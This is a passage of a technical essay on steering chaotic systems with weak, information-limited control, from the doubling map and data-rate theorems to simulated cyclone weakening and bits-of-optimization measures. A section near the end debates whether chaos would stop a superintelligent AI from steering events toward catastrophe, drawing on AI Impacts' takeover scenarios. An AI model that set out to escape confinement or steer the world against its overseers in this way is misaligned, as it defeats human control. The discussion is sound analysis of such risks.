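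Noise can push the system off the orbit, and the agent may have to wait a very long time for the system to come near it. On the doubling map, a typical trajectory spends only 2⁻¹⁹ of its time in the window where the one-question controller works, so the agent would wait about half a million steps on average.

Also in 1990, Shinbrot, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke introduced *targeting*, which shortens the wait by steering the trajectory towards the orbit. Sensitivity helps because a weak early push can send the system to distant states. On the doubling map, a kick of at most 2⁻²⁰ can bring the system into the window by step 20 from any starting point. But to land in a window 2⁻¹⁹ wide after 20 doublings, the agent must set the position at time 0 to within 2⁻³⁹, about one part in 550 billion.

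With feedback, the agent doesn't need such a precise measurement. It can calculate a path that starts very close to the system's present position and ends at the target, then hold the system near that path as it would near 0. No measurement then has to be much finer than a millionth. The agent would need slightly stronger kicks and slightly more than one bit per step to leave room for error.

### The data-rate theorem

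Control engineers arrived at the same limit by asking how fast a sensor must send data to a controller. For a quantity that grows by a factor A at each step, the answer in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) is that a controller can keep it bounded if and only if the data rate exceeds log₂ A bits per step. For a linear system with several directions, the *data-rate theorem* requires

R > Σ log₂|μᵢ|, summed over the directions with |μᵢ| > 1

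R is the data rate and the μᵢ are the eigenvalues, which are the growth factors along the different directions. Directions that shrink by themselves don't add to the required data rate.

Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, notes that a controller with n bits of information can distinguish at most 2ⁿ states, and so can choose among at most 2ⁿ actions. If the number of possible states grows faster than 2ⁿ, some of them must escape control.

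A simple calculation explains why the rate must exceed the threshold when there is noise. Suppose a quantity doubles at each step and then receives a disturbance from a range of width Ω. If its possible values span a width W, a measurement of R bits narrows them to W/2^R, and the next step widens them to 2W/2^R + Ω. The width stays constant if

W = Ω / (1 − 2^(1−R))

With one bit per step, the range grows without limit. With two bits, the quantity stays within a range of 2Ω, and with three, within 1.33Ω.

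On the doubling map without noise, the data-rate theorem and the Touchette–Lloyd theorem give the same minimum of one bit per step. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem concerns a single action and applies to nonlinear systems too, but it does not guarantee that any controller can reach the limit. The data-rate theorem concerns control that continues indefinitely, and for linear systems it also guarantees that a sufficient rate exists. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) points out that successive measurements often overlap, and that only the new information in each one lowers the entropy further. The two limits are comparable only if the controller's information is counted without this overlap.

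If the channel between sensor and controller is noisy, a capacity above the threshold may not be enough, because the system amplifies every error until the controller detects it. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that over many ordinary noisy channels, the probability of a large deviation can fall no faster than a power of its size, so very large deviations are not especially rare.

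Precise control also requires more information than stability alone. In *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) proved that a controller, including one for a noisy or nonlinear system, needs information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to rise if control stopped. They measure this information as the transfer entropy from the state to the control actions. For the perfect stabilizer, it was the transfer entropy in the opposite direction, from actions to state, that was zero.

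The stabilizer's own requirement is easy to work out. Suppose it must keep the displacement's variance at P, against disturbances of variance N. Doubling raises the variance to 4P, and the action must bring it down to P − N to leave room for the next disturbance. Each bit of information can at best quarter the variance, so the stabilizer needs

½ log₂[4P/(P − N)] bits per step

The information needed from the state is close to one bit if P is very large, 1.5 bits if P is twice N, and 4.3 bits if P is only 1 per cent above N. It is unlimited for a perfect stabilizer, with P equal to N.

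### Staying in a region costs less

For linear systems, the same threshold applies to reaching a point and to staying in a region. For nonlinear systems, these are fundamentally different problems, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019). *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) also states that adding up a nonlinear system's expansion rates does not necessarily give the required data rate.

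Keeping a system within a chaotic set can require little data, because chaotic motion that never leaves the set needs no correction. Kawan's main result is that the minimum data rate is at least the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents minus the entropy rate of the motion that stays inside the set. Kawan proves that this bound is exact in two extreme cases, when the set contains an attractor and when it contains no chaotic motion.

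Kawan's theorem is for reversible systems, but the same counting works for the doubling map. Keeping the position anywhere between 0 and 1 requires 1 − 1 = 0 bits per step, because the position stays in that range without control. Keeping it on one chosen orbit requires 1 − 0 = 1 bit per step.

Keeping it out of the top quarter of the interval takes an intermediate amount of information. Positions there begin with the binary digits 11, so a trajectory avoids the quarter if its digits never contain two 1s in a row. The number of such sequences grows by a factor of about 1.618 per digit, compared with 2 for all sequences. The permitted motion therefore has an entropy rate of log₂ 1.618 = 0.69 bits per step, and an agent with very weak kicks needs at least 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 bits per step to keep the trajectory out of the quarter.

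Avoiding a region can also take less force than following an orbit. Capeáns, Sabuco and Sanjuán (2018), in *Partial control of chaos*, study systems that behave chaotically for a while and then settle into something undesirable. At each step, the system moves, a random disturbance of at most ξ₀ shifts it, and the controller responds with a correction of at most u₀:

qₙ₊₁ = f(qₙ) + ξₙ + uₙ

A computer first works out a *safe set*, starting with the whole region where the system should stay. It then removes every point from which some permitted disturbance could carry the system too far for a correction to bring it back into the set. Shrinking the set can make other points unsafe, so the computer repeats the process until nothing changes. If any points remain, the controller can keep the system among them forever.

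One test used Lorenz's three-variable model of convection, at a setting where the chaotic motion eventually gives way to steady rotation. Corrections of at most 0.055 kept the successive peaks of one variable, z, between 27.3 and 30.7 despite disturbances of up to 0.080. In a model of predators and prey, corrections of at most 0.0076 prevented the predators from dying out despite disturbances of up to 0.0114.

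Holding a system near one unstable point would take corrections at least as large as the largest disturbance, because the dynamics also push the system away. If the safe set has several pieces, the controller can choose which one to return the system to. Suppose two safe points lie 0.08 apart and the dynamics take both to the midpoint between them. After a disturbance of up to 0.08 in either direction, the system is never more than 0.04 from one of the two points, so a correction of at most 0.04 is always enough. Folding in a chaotic system makes such arrangements possible because it brings different states together.

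Partial control still steers the system, but towards a large safe set rather than along a trajectory the controller chooses. The disturbances largely determine which part of the set the system visits next, and the motion stays chaotic. Partial control requires less force but no less knowledge, since the controller must know the dynamics and see where each disturbance has left the system before it responds.

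### How much can one observed bit unlock?

John Wentworth asked on the online forum LessWrong whether observing one more bit can ever add more than one bit to an agent's power to choose outcomes. It might seem that it can't, since one bit of information removes at most one extra bit of entropy. In his setup, an agent is given a random goal and acts on both the goal and what it observes. Its "bits of optimization" are the most information that the outcome could carry about the goal.

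The conjecture holds if the outcome is the exclusive-or of the agent's action and a hidden coin toss. The agent scores zero if it can't see the coin and one bit if it can. But the conjecture fails for a lock where the agent enters a 50-bit password and a million-bit message. If the password is right, the outcome is the message, and otherwise it is all zeros. An agent that has to guess the password scores less than a billionth of a bit, while one that has observed it scores a million bits.

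Observing a single bit can have a similarly large effect. Suppose a million-bit number gets through only if a hidden coin toss matches whether the number is odd or even. An agent that can't see the coin gets half its numbers through and scores about 500,000 bits, while one that can see it scores 999,999. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023), the pseudonymous writer dr_s concludes that there is no limit to how much optimization one observed bit can make possible.

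This is consistent with the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, because Wentworth's score measures how many outcomes the agent can choose between, while the theorem measures how much uncertainty the agent removes. In the password example, the outcome without the agent is all zeros, so there is no uncertainty to remove. Replacing the zeros with a chosen message therefore scores a million bits on Wentworth's measure and zero on Touchette and Lloyd's.

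Suppose instead that the space for the message starts out full of random digits, which remain if the password is wrong. Opening the lock then removes a million bits of entropy. The theorem still holds because ΔH(open, max) is a maximum over all possible starting distributions, including one in which the password is certain to be whatever a blind agent enters. That agent would also remove a million bits, so the theorem's limit is a million and fifty. Touchette and Lloyd note that this term can't be calculated from the actual starting distribution alone. The theorem would be false if the term included only what a blind agent could achieve without knowing the password.

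The limit is much tighter in a closed world that never destroys information. In dr_s's model of such a world, a lock can only swap the random digits with the message, not overwrite them. No fixed sequence of swaps lowers the entropy of the whole world, so by the theorem, 50 observed bits can lower it by at most 50 bits. The agent puts a million digits in order in one place by moving a million random digits to another.

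The agent also needs to know how the lock works. According to dr_s, writing that knowledge out in full takes more bits than the optimization it makes possible, although regular laws of nature allow a much shorter description. Someone or something must already have set up the world so that a short password has a large effect.

Unlike a lock of this kind, the doubling map gives the agent at most one more bit of choice at step 20 for each binary digit of the starting point it knows. An ordinary sensor has to read 30 digits to give the agent 10 bits of choice, because the map amplifies both the agent's kick and any error in its knowledge of the starting point by a factor of a million.

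## Can sensitivity to small changes be used for control in practice?

An agent with feedback can control a chaotic system without knowing its starting point to 30 digits. Meteorologists have asked whether weak, well-aimed pushes could steer the weather. So far they have tested this only in computer simulations, ranging from three-variable models to a model of a whole tropical cyclone.

Simulations can make control look too easy. A researcher can simulate a storm, then simulate it again with a small change, and report that the change weakened it. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) object in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* that this method treats the first run as a perfect forecast, even at lead times where any real forecast would have failed. A researcher who picks a change this way is like the steering agent with an exact x₀.

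### Control from noisy readings

Miyoshi and Sun (2022) proposed a fairer test in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*. One simulation, the *nature run*, stands in for the real atmosphere. The controller receives only readings of the nature run with random errors added, and combines them with its own model to estimate the present state. It then forecasts from that estimate, chooses a push, and applies it to the nature run. The cycle repeats with the next readings.

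Their test system was the three-variable model of convection from Lorenz's 1963 paper. Its trajectory traces a butterfly shape, circling on one wing for a while and then switching to the other at irregular times. The controller had to keep the trajectory on one wing. It ran three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the current state. If one forecast switched wings and another did not, the difference between their starting states gave the direction to push the system. According to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), the controlled system stayed on the chosen wing at least 80 per cent of the time.

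In *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems*, Sawada (2024) repeated the experiment with readings every 8 time steps and a typical error of 1.4 in each variable. Miyoshi and Sun's method worked best with pushes of size 0.05, about 28 times smaller than the reading error, chosen using 300-step forecasts. The system still sometimes escaped at this setting. Miyoshi and Sun had reported that their method does not work with forecasts shorter than 200 steps.

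Such small pushes can work because the system amplifies them. The model's Lyapunov exponent is about 1.3 bits per 100 steps, so a small push grows about 15-fold on average over 300 steps, and by more if the system is about to switch wings. Errors grow by only 7 or 8 per cent between one set of readings and the next. By the data-rate theorem, holding the system on a chosen path takes only about a tenth of a bit per set of readings, so crude readings are enough as long as they continue.

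Sawada's own method, *ensemble Kalman control*, rests on a similarity between forecasting and control. To estimate the present weather, forecasters look for the smallest correction to their previous estimate that explains the latest observations. A controller looks for the smallest push that brings the future close to a target. Sawada therefore treats the target as if it were an observation from the future, and uses the forecasters' own software to find the present state x that would best explain it. That means minimizing

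J(x) = ½ (x − x̄)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − x̄) + ½ (r − h(x_T))² / c

Here x̄ is the best estimate of the present state, and P describes its uncertainty, calculated from the spread of the forecasts. The state x would develop into x_T by the end of the forecast, h(x_T) scores that outcome, and r is the target score. The push is the difference between the minimizing x and x̄. The first term penalizes large pushes, and a small c puts more weight on reaching the target. Because the first term divides by P, it penalizes pushes least in the directions where the forecasts differ most, which in a chaotic system tend to be the directions in which small differences grow.

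With three forecasts and a small enough c, this controller kept the system on its wing throughout about 16,000 cycles. It worked with much shorter forecasts than Miyoshi and Sun's method, but the pushes then had to be larger because their effects had less time to grow. But long forecasts confined the system to a small part of the wing, where it followed a periodic orbit, and at one setting of c the system left its original attractor.

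These controllers had large advantages because they knew the exact equations of the nature run, could observe and push all three variables, and faced no random disturbances in the motion. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) used a controller that observed only part of a larger model, a ring of variables that represents the weather around a circle of latitude. It still avoided extreme events with small pushes.

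In *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model*, Liu, Huang and Lall (2025) used Lorenz's 1984 model, in which one variable is the strength of the jet stream and two others describe large eddies that draw energy from it. They varied the temperature contrast that drives the jet with the seasons and added random noise at every step. They aimed to prevent very strong eddies with as little effort as possible.

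Two controllers used different rules for deciding when to act. The first acted when the local Lyapunov exponent, the growth rate of small differences near the current state, passed a high threshold. The second used a statistical model that sorted the system's behaviour into nine hidden states and estimated the chance of moving between them at each time of year. One state contained over 90 per cent of the strongest eddies, so this controller acted when the system was likely to enter it. It intervened in only 2.5 per cent of the steps and substantially reduced the extreme peaks.

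The dangerous state also had the highest local Lyapunov exponents, so a push has the most effect when it is most needed. But the controller still had to check the system at every step to detect that state, and Liu and colleagues assumed that it could observe every variable. They acknowledge that their model is highly simplified and does not represent any physical means of intervention, such as cloud seeding.

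### Weakening a simulated cyclone

Between 1962 and 1981, aircraft in Project STORMFURY seeded real tropical cyclones with silver iodide to try to weaken them, but researchers never confirmed a robust effect. Sawada and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to run a control simulation experiment on a realistic model of the atmosphere.

The model covered an area 2,000 kilometres square with a grid spacing of 5 kilometres and 50 vertical levels, over a sea with a uniform temperature of 300 kelvin. The researchers generated 101 starting states that differed only by small random changes in humidity. One became the nature run, and the other 100 formed the controller's ensemble. The storm developed for 72 hours. For the next 96 hours, the controller used hourly observations to estimate the state of the nature run. The observations were dense and accurate, covering wind, humidity and temperature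 at every second grid point, with a typical wind error of only 0.1 metres per second.

The controller then intervened once an hour for 72 hours, each time using a one-hour forecast. The pressure at the storm's centre, in the model's lowest layer, was about 955 hectopascals. The target was 960, because weaker storms have higher central pressure. The controller could only remove water vapour, and only from the lowest layer within 500 kilometres of the centre.

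Without a filter, the method would have changed the humidity almost everywhere in that region. To change fewer grid points, the researchers divided each proposed change by the uncertainty of the estimate at that point, then dropped every change whose ratio was below a fraction λ of the largest ratio. (This λ is not the Lyapunov exponent.) Setting λ to 0 keeps every change, while setting it to 1 keeps the change at only one grid point.

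The storm weakened at λ = 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.925, and its strongest winds dropped substantially. At the three lowest settings, it began to weaken within the first 24 hours. At 0.9 and 0.925, it took longer but ended up about as weak. At 0.95, the setting with the fewest interventions, the method failed.

The controller mostly dried the air about 250 kilometres from the centre, on the side with the most active thunderstorms, and followed that side as it moved counterclockwise. Nobody had programmed this strategy into it. The drying left less moisture to condense in the eyewall, the ring of tall clouds around the centre, so condensation released less heat there and the storm's warm core cooled.

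Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, or about 40 grid cells. A 2022 study of artificial ocean cooling found that weakening a cyclone would require cooling an area of the order of 100,000 square kilometres, and concluded that this was infeasible. But within its small area, the controller removed about 0.5 grams of water vapour from every kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres. Sawada and colleagues call this substantial, equating it to a 25 to 50 per cent cut in evaporation from the sea surface. Over 1,000 square kilometres, one intervention would remove nearly 300,000 tonnes of water.

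Sawada and colleagues ran each setting on a single storm, leave the success rate to later work, and do not claim to have shown that cyclones are controllable. Surfactant films spread on the water can reportedly halve evaporation under ideal conditions, but their performance on a real ocean and their environmental side effects are unknown. Moving the intervention to a new place every hour would also be difficult. The controller used the same model as the nature run, so the experiments did not test how well it works when its model of the physics is wrong.

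Most of the effect probably comes from removing water vapor, although they describe their method as exploiting chaos. Evaporated seawater fuels a tropical cyclone, so removing some of it just upstream of the eyewall would weaken the storm even if the storm were not chaotic. The controller also based each push on a forecast of only one hour, and by Lorenz's estimates a push grows little in that time. In the butterfly model, by contrast, pushes could grow 15-fold over the longest forecasts.

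Sensitivity still mattered in choosing where to act, since some places affected the eyewall much more than others. But a non-chaotic system can also respond more strongly in some places than in others, as the pendulum does at the top of its swing. The failure at λ = 0.95 also suggests that this controller needed some minimum amount of drying, however well targeted. Two further runs would help to separate the explanations, one removing the same amount of vapour at randomly chosen places and the other halving every intervention to see whether the effect also halves. If the storm weakened roughly in proportion to the vapour removed, chaos would have contributed little.

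### AI weather models and missing butterflies

Liu and colleagues consider it impractical to search for the best pushes in a full physical model of the atmosphere, and hope to use AI weather models instead. These neural networks, trained on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather, run far faster than physical models and forecast better by many measures. But several studies have found that the AI models underestimate the growth of very small disturbances, and researchers disagree about whether this is a defect.

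The disagreement is about the butterfly effect in a stricter sense than ordinary chaos, where smaller disturbances grow faster than larger ones. The finite-size Lyapunov exponent measures this difference. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AI models do not reproduce it. The models are still chaotic, but small and large disturbances grow at the same modest rate.

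Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, which leave out small-scale motion and usually record the weather only every few hours. They tested this on a version of the Lorenz-96 model in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, but its learned Lyapunov exponent was about 8 times too small. An identical network trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the exponent fairly well and showed rapid growth of small errors, like that of the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were about 7 times worse.

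The researchers found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, an AI model that comes in separate versions for different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and tiny disturbances grew slowly in it. Disturbances grew much faster in the 1-hour version, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The researchers do not say that the 1-hour version has the true butterfly effect, and they note that it produces small-scale variation that the training data barely contain.

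The same networks can also learn to predict the weather backwards in time. One remained skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. This should be practically impossible for the real atmosphere, because friction and mixing destroy information about earlier states, and small errors grow very rapidly when the equations run in reverse. The networks' success is further evidence that they have learned a smoother system than the real one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider this smoothness useful for predicting large weather patterns but a flaw in representing the physics.

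Most of these tests used models that make a single forecast. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four models designed to produce a realistic range of forecasts with a leading physical model, over five days from one starting date. In all four, differences between forecasts spread from small scales to large ones, as expected, but Chen and colleagues conclude that the models do not reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales well. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, however, the differences in three of the models started near their maximum, so they had little room to grow. The clearest failure was in NeuralGCM-ENS, a hybrid of a physical model and a neural network, where the differences started more than ten times smaller than in the physical model and remained smaller.

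Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, defend the AI models. They took forecasts by GraphCast, another AI model, and adjusted the starting state until the forecast matched the observed weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent. When they fitted forecasts to 32 days of weather at a time for a subset of these dates, some skill remained at 33 days. They argue that if small-scale errors spread quickly to large scales, no starting state should give skilful forecasts beyond about two weeks. They therefore consider the missing error growth in AI models "not necessarily a deficiency".

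This argument is weaker than it looks because the adjustments used knowledge of the future. For any record of 30 left and right halves, even one produced by tossing a coin, the doubling map has a starting point that reproduces it exactly, namely the one whose binary digits spell out the record. The existence of that point does not make coin tosses predictable. GraphCast is chaotic too, with small errors doubling in about a day, so fine adjustments to its starting state have large effects weeks later. Vonich and Hakim had to switch to higher-precision arithmetic to fit more than 14 days, as expected if the later weather depends on ever finer digits of the starting state.

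In effect, Vonich and Hakim steered GraphCast along a chosen path. When they gave the same adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Some of the adjustments must therefore have corrected real errors in the starting data, but much of the benefit was specific to GraphCast. They acknowledge this, and leave open whether anyone could find such starting states in time for a real forecast.

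If small differences grow too slowly in a learned model, an influence score computed from it will be too low, even if the slow growth improves the model's forecasts. Suppose a network trained on coarse records of the doubling map learned an exponent of 1/8 of a bit per step instead of 1, the same proportional error as in the Lorenz-96 test. By step 20, the range of the agent's kicks would grow less than 6-fold in the learned model, to under a hundredth of a cell. The empowerment computed from the model would be almost zero, while the true value with x₀ known is 10 bits.

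Over longer periods the error goes the other way, because the learned model also underestimates how fast the agent's uncertainty about the state grows. If the agent knows x₀ to within 2⁻²⁵, its true score falls to zero by step 25. In the learned model, its kicks would take until step 160 to cover the whole interval, and the score would then be 5 bits. So a learned model can underestimate the influence of a tiny push and also indicate lasting control where there is none. Two versions of the same model, such as the 24-hour and 1-hour versions of Pangu-Weather, could give very different scores for the same action. Anyone scoring influence with such a model should first check how fast disturbances of the relevant size grow in it.

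### Does chaos limit very capable agents?

Writers on artificial intelligence have debated whether chaos would limit even an agent far more intelligent than any human. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, in an investigation for the research group AI Impacts, argue that it would, because chaos limits prediction no matter how intelligent the agent is, and therefore limits any skill that depends on prediction.

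AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* considers a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the ball travels at least L = 5 centimetres between bounces. Each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's position by at least 2L/R, which is 5, so an error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² metres, or 2.4 centimetres, after 12 bounces. That is larger than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics rules out a much more precise launch, so a superintelligence would face the same limit.

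The calculated limit of 12 bounces is correct for open-loop control, in which nobody touches the ball after the launch. An agent that could measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce could keep it bouncing indefinitely, because the errors to correct would be only about half a millimetre each time. This would take at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of measurement per bounce.

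One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* objects that the unpredictability of a system with no agent in it does not support the post's conclusion about skill. The post acknowledges that professional players do well by catching the ball and sending it up ramps that return it to them, which avoids the chaotic part of the table. According to a post by the writer Gwern, quoted in the same thread, professionals can play for days without losing a ball. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if chaos made planning impossible, humans could not plan either, so what matters is how much predictable structure humans have not yet discovered.

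The simulations support the claim that a capable agent can keep to predictable regions. With long forecasts, Sawada's controller held the butterfly model in a small part of one wing, well away from where trajectories switch wings. The commenter also argues that a system which is extremely sensitive in some places must be extremely insensitive in others, but this is not true in general. The doubling map is equally sensitive everywhere, so an agent has no less sensitive region to move to and must keep correcting.

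Others argue that chaos makes systems easier to steer, because an agent that knows the dynamics and the present state well enough can control the future with arbitrarily weak actions. This is true of the doubling map without noise and nearly true of the butterfly model. But holding a noisy system on a chosen path takes corrections at least as strong as the noise, however much the agent knows. The cyclone controller had better observations than any real forecaster and still had to remove enormous amounts of water.

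In a more careful version of the point, the same LessWrong commenter says that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. Sawada's results fit this well, since longer forecasts could substitute for stronger pushes and vice versa. Some of the commenter's other examples do not use sensitivity at all. A rapidly vibrating support can hold a pendulum upright, but only by suppressing the instability with a strong, constant input. Changing taxes and insurance so that fewer people live on hurricane-prone coasts avoids the need to control the weather.

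Another reply is that steering a chaotic system takes continued contact with it, and on this point the two sides are closer than they appear. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) grants that people can partly control the weather, but only by adjusting their actions daily as the uncertainties grow. All the successful controllers described above worked in this way. Even the one that acted in only 2.5 per cent of steps observed the system at every step. None of the experiments supports the kind of story that AI Impacts calls ridiculous, in which a confined AI says a few words that change someone's tone of voice and set off a long, planned chain of events ending in catastrophe. But they also give no reason to think that chaos would stop an agent that can keep observing and acting.

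Rival controllers could prevent this kind of control, or at least make it much harder. None of the experiments included a rival, but the doubling map shows what to expect. A rival that notices an agent's kick one step later needs a kick twice as large to cancel it, and one that notices ten steps later needs a kick about 1,000 times as large. A fast rival can therefore cancel a small kick with a small kick of its own, without understanding what the first was for, while a slow rival may be unable to cancel it.

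A rival can also disrupt steering without measuring anything. If it adds a random kick of up to 2⁻²⁰ after the agent's last action, then 20 steps later the system is equally likely to be anywhere. An agent that can still observe and act can correct for the kick, but the kick doubles before the agent can respond. So to hold the system near a chosen point against a rival that does this at every step, the agent needs an actuator at least twice as strong as the rival's, even with perfect measurements.

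## How do measures of optimization score the same systems?

A random kicker and a skilled controller can have the same empowerment, although only the controller chooses where the system goes. Several writers on LessWrong have tried to measure this choosing, which they call *optimization*. They say an agent optimizes when it makes a few outcomes much more likely than they would otherwise be.

John Wentworth counts this in bits. Suppose a marble is equally likely to lie in any of 16 slots in a box, and someone tips and shakes the box until the marble lies in one of the four slots on the lower side. Tipping the box has halved the possibilities twice, which makes two bits of optimization. In general, the number of bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p, the distribution of outcomes with the optimizer, and q, a *reference distribution* without it:

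D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

For the marble, p is 1/4 in each of the four slots and q is 1/16, so the divergence is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. (This is not the quantity in Wentworth's question about what one observed bit can add, although he used the same phrase for both.)

### Optimization at a distance

Wentworth counts only effects on things far from the optimizer, where distance is the number of intermediate steps of cause and effect. Someone planning a party, for example, affects an event many such steps ahead. Without this restriction, everything would trivially optimize something, since even a rock could be said to optimize for doing whatever it does.

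Suppose the steps form a chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ and so on. M₀ is the agent's output, and each later M is a complete snapshot of whatever carries its effects onward. The agent changes the distribution of M₀ but not the rules by which one snapshot leads to the next. Wentworth proved that the bits of optimization can then never increase along the chain. The proof writes the divergence for two neighbouring snapshots together in two ways:

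D(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ) + D(Mᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ)

D(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ₊₁) + D(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₊₁)

The term D(Mᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ) compares what someone who knows the present snapshot should expect next, with and without the optimizer. It is zero because the rules are the same in both cases. Therefore

D(Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ) − D(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₊₁)

The last term is a divergence, which is never negative, so no step can add bits. It equals the number of bits lost in the step, and it measures how much the optimizer's presence should change a reconstruction of the earlier snapshot from the later one alone.

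This is closely related to the second law of thermodynamics. If the reference distribution is uniform and stays uniform, a fall in divergence is equivalent to a rise in entropy.

An amplifier also cannot add bits under this measure. One reader imagined sending a few lines of code to a remote server, where they start a superintelligence that reorganizes the world. If the code is 1,000 bits long, random typing would produce it with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the sender has applied at most 1,000 bits of optimization, however thorough the reorganization. Wentworth agreed, and added that the sender would need more bits to choose a particular goal for the superintelligence. A chaotic system likewise amplifies the effect of a kick without adding to the bits used to choose it.

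### Ten bits on the doubling map

Suppose an agent can set the starting point of the doubling map directly, and puts x₀ somewhere in a chosen interval of width 2⁻¹⁰, with every position in it equally likely. Without the agent, x₀ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Inside the chosen interval, the density is 1,024 times the reference density, so the agent has applied 10 bits. Each step doubles the interval's width and halves the density, while the reference stays uniform. After n steps, for n up to 10, the divergence is

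D = log₂ 2^(10−n) = 10 − n bits

The map removes one bit per step, and none remains after ten steps.

Every position has two possible predecessors, one in each half of the interval. For example, 0.6 can come from 0.3 or 0.8. The loss is exactly one bit because the two are equally likely under the reference distribution, but someone who knows which interval the agent chose also knows which predecessor is correct.

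Finer placement only delays the loss. *Dynamics, Thermodynamics, and Time-Asymmetry* calls a map *exact* if it eventually spreads every set of nonzero size over the whole space, and gives the doubling map as an example. A map brings every starting density's divergence from the uniform distribution down to zero if and only if it is exact.

Yet the same stretching raises the empowerment of an agent with weak kicks by one bit per step between steps 10 and 20. The steering agent shows how both results can be true. Suppose x₀ is equally likely to be anywhere, and the agent aims only precisely enough to land in its target cell at step 20, with every position in the cell equally likely. Right after the kick, the system is in one of about a million intervals that lead to the cell, each 2⁻³⁰ wide. Their total length is 2⁻¹⁰, so the steering agent has also applied 10 bits. It has constrained binary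 digits 21 to 30 of the position, rather than digits 1 to 10, which the agent that set x₀ directly fixed.

| Step | Agent that sets x₀, exact position | Steering agent, exact position | Steering agent, ten-digit reading | Empowerment, x₀ known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5.04 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
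| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The steering agent loses nothing before step 20, because until then the map deletes only digits that the agent never constrained. Its score on the ten-digit reading even rises from zero to 10 bits. This does not contradict the theorem, because the readings are incomplete snapshots. Each one leaves out digits that affect the next reading, and those are the digits the agent has changed.

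Bits of optimization measure how narrowly one pattern of behaviour concentrates the outcome over time. Empowerment measures how many different readings the agent could produce at a given step, and its definition allows a new, finer choice of kick for each step considered. Empowerment therefore stays at 10 bits after step 20, while the effect of any one kick of limited precision fades.

### Choosing the reference

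All of these divergences depend on a uniform reference. One reader illustrated Wentworth's theorem with an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second. A player supplies 36 million bits in an hour, so it seems that nobody could use that hour to bring about an outcome whose initial probability was below 2^(−36,000,000). Other readers objected that this treats an absent player as one who presses keys at random, when an absent player presses nothing. If the reference is instead a player who presses nothing, any key press has a reference probability of zero, the divergence is infinite, and the theorem sets no limit.

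The choice of reference distribution can completely change the scores in a chaotic system, even though the proof holds for any reference. If the start is fixed at 0.3 and the reference is an idle agent, that reference assigns all its probability to one cell at step 20. The random agent then scores infinitely many bits because it usually ends up in a different cell. If the starting points are spread evenly, the idle and random agents both score zero and the steering agent scores 10, which is the desired ranking. Wentworth agreed with a commenter that the origin of the reference distribution was outside the scope of this work, and was much the same question as where the probabilities in statistical mechanics come from.

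Empowerment avoids the problem by building its reference from the agent's own options. Mutual information is itself an average divergence:

I(A;S) = Σ p(a) · D( p(s|a) ‖ p(s) )

The reference p(s) is the distribution of readings when the agent draws its actions from p(a). An action therefore scores higher the more its result differs from the agent's average result, and no outcome counts as better than another.

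Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure, from *Measuring Optimization Power*, does rank the outcomes, so it requires the agent's order of preference and a way of measuring the space of outcomes. In the version that *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews, the score is −log₂ of the probability of getting an outcome at least as good by default. An agent that achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits. On the doubling map, the steering agent scores 10 bits if its target cell ranks first. But the random agent scores about 1.4 bits on average by luck, so a small positive score is not evidence of optimization.

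A measure that ranks outcomes still needs a default distribution, and one commenter on the review argues that finding the right one is the whole problem. A sensible measure should reflect that a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, but it can do so only through the disputed default probabilities. Using the sizes of preferences as well as their order adds another problem. Wentworth has shown that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing a quantity measured in bits. The review points out that multiplying all the utilities by ten would then multiply the bits by ten without changing the agent's preferences.

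### Reversible chaos

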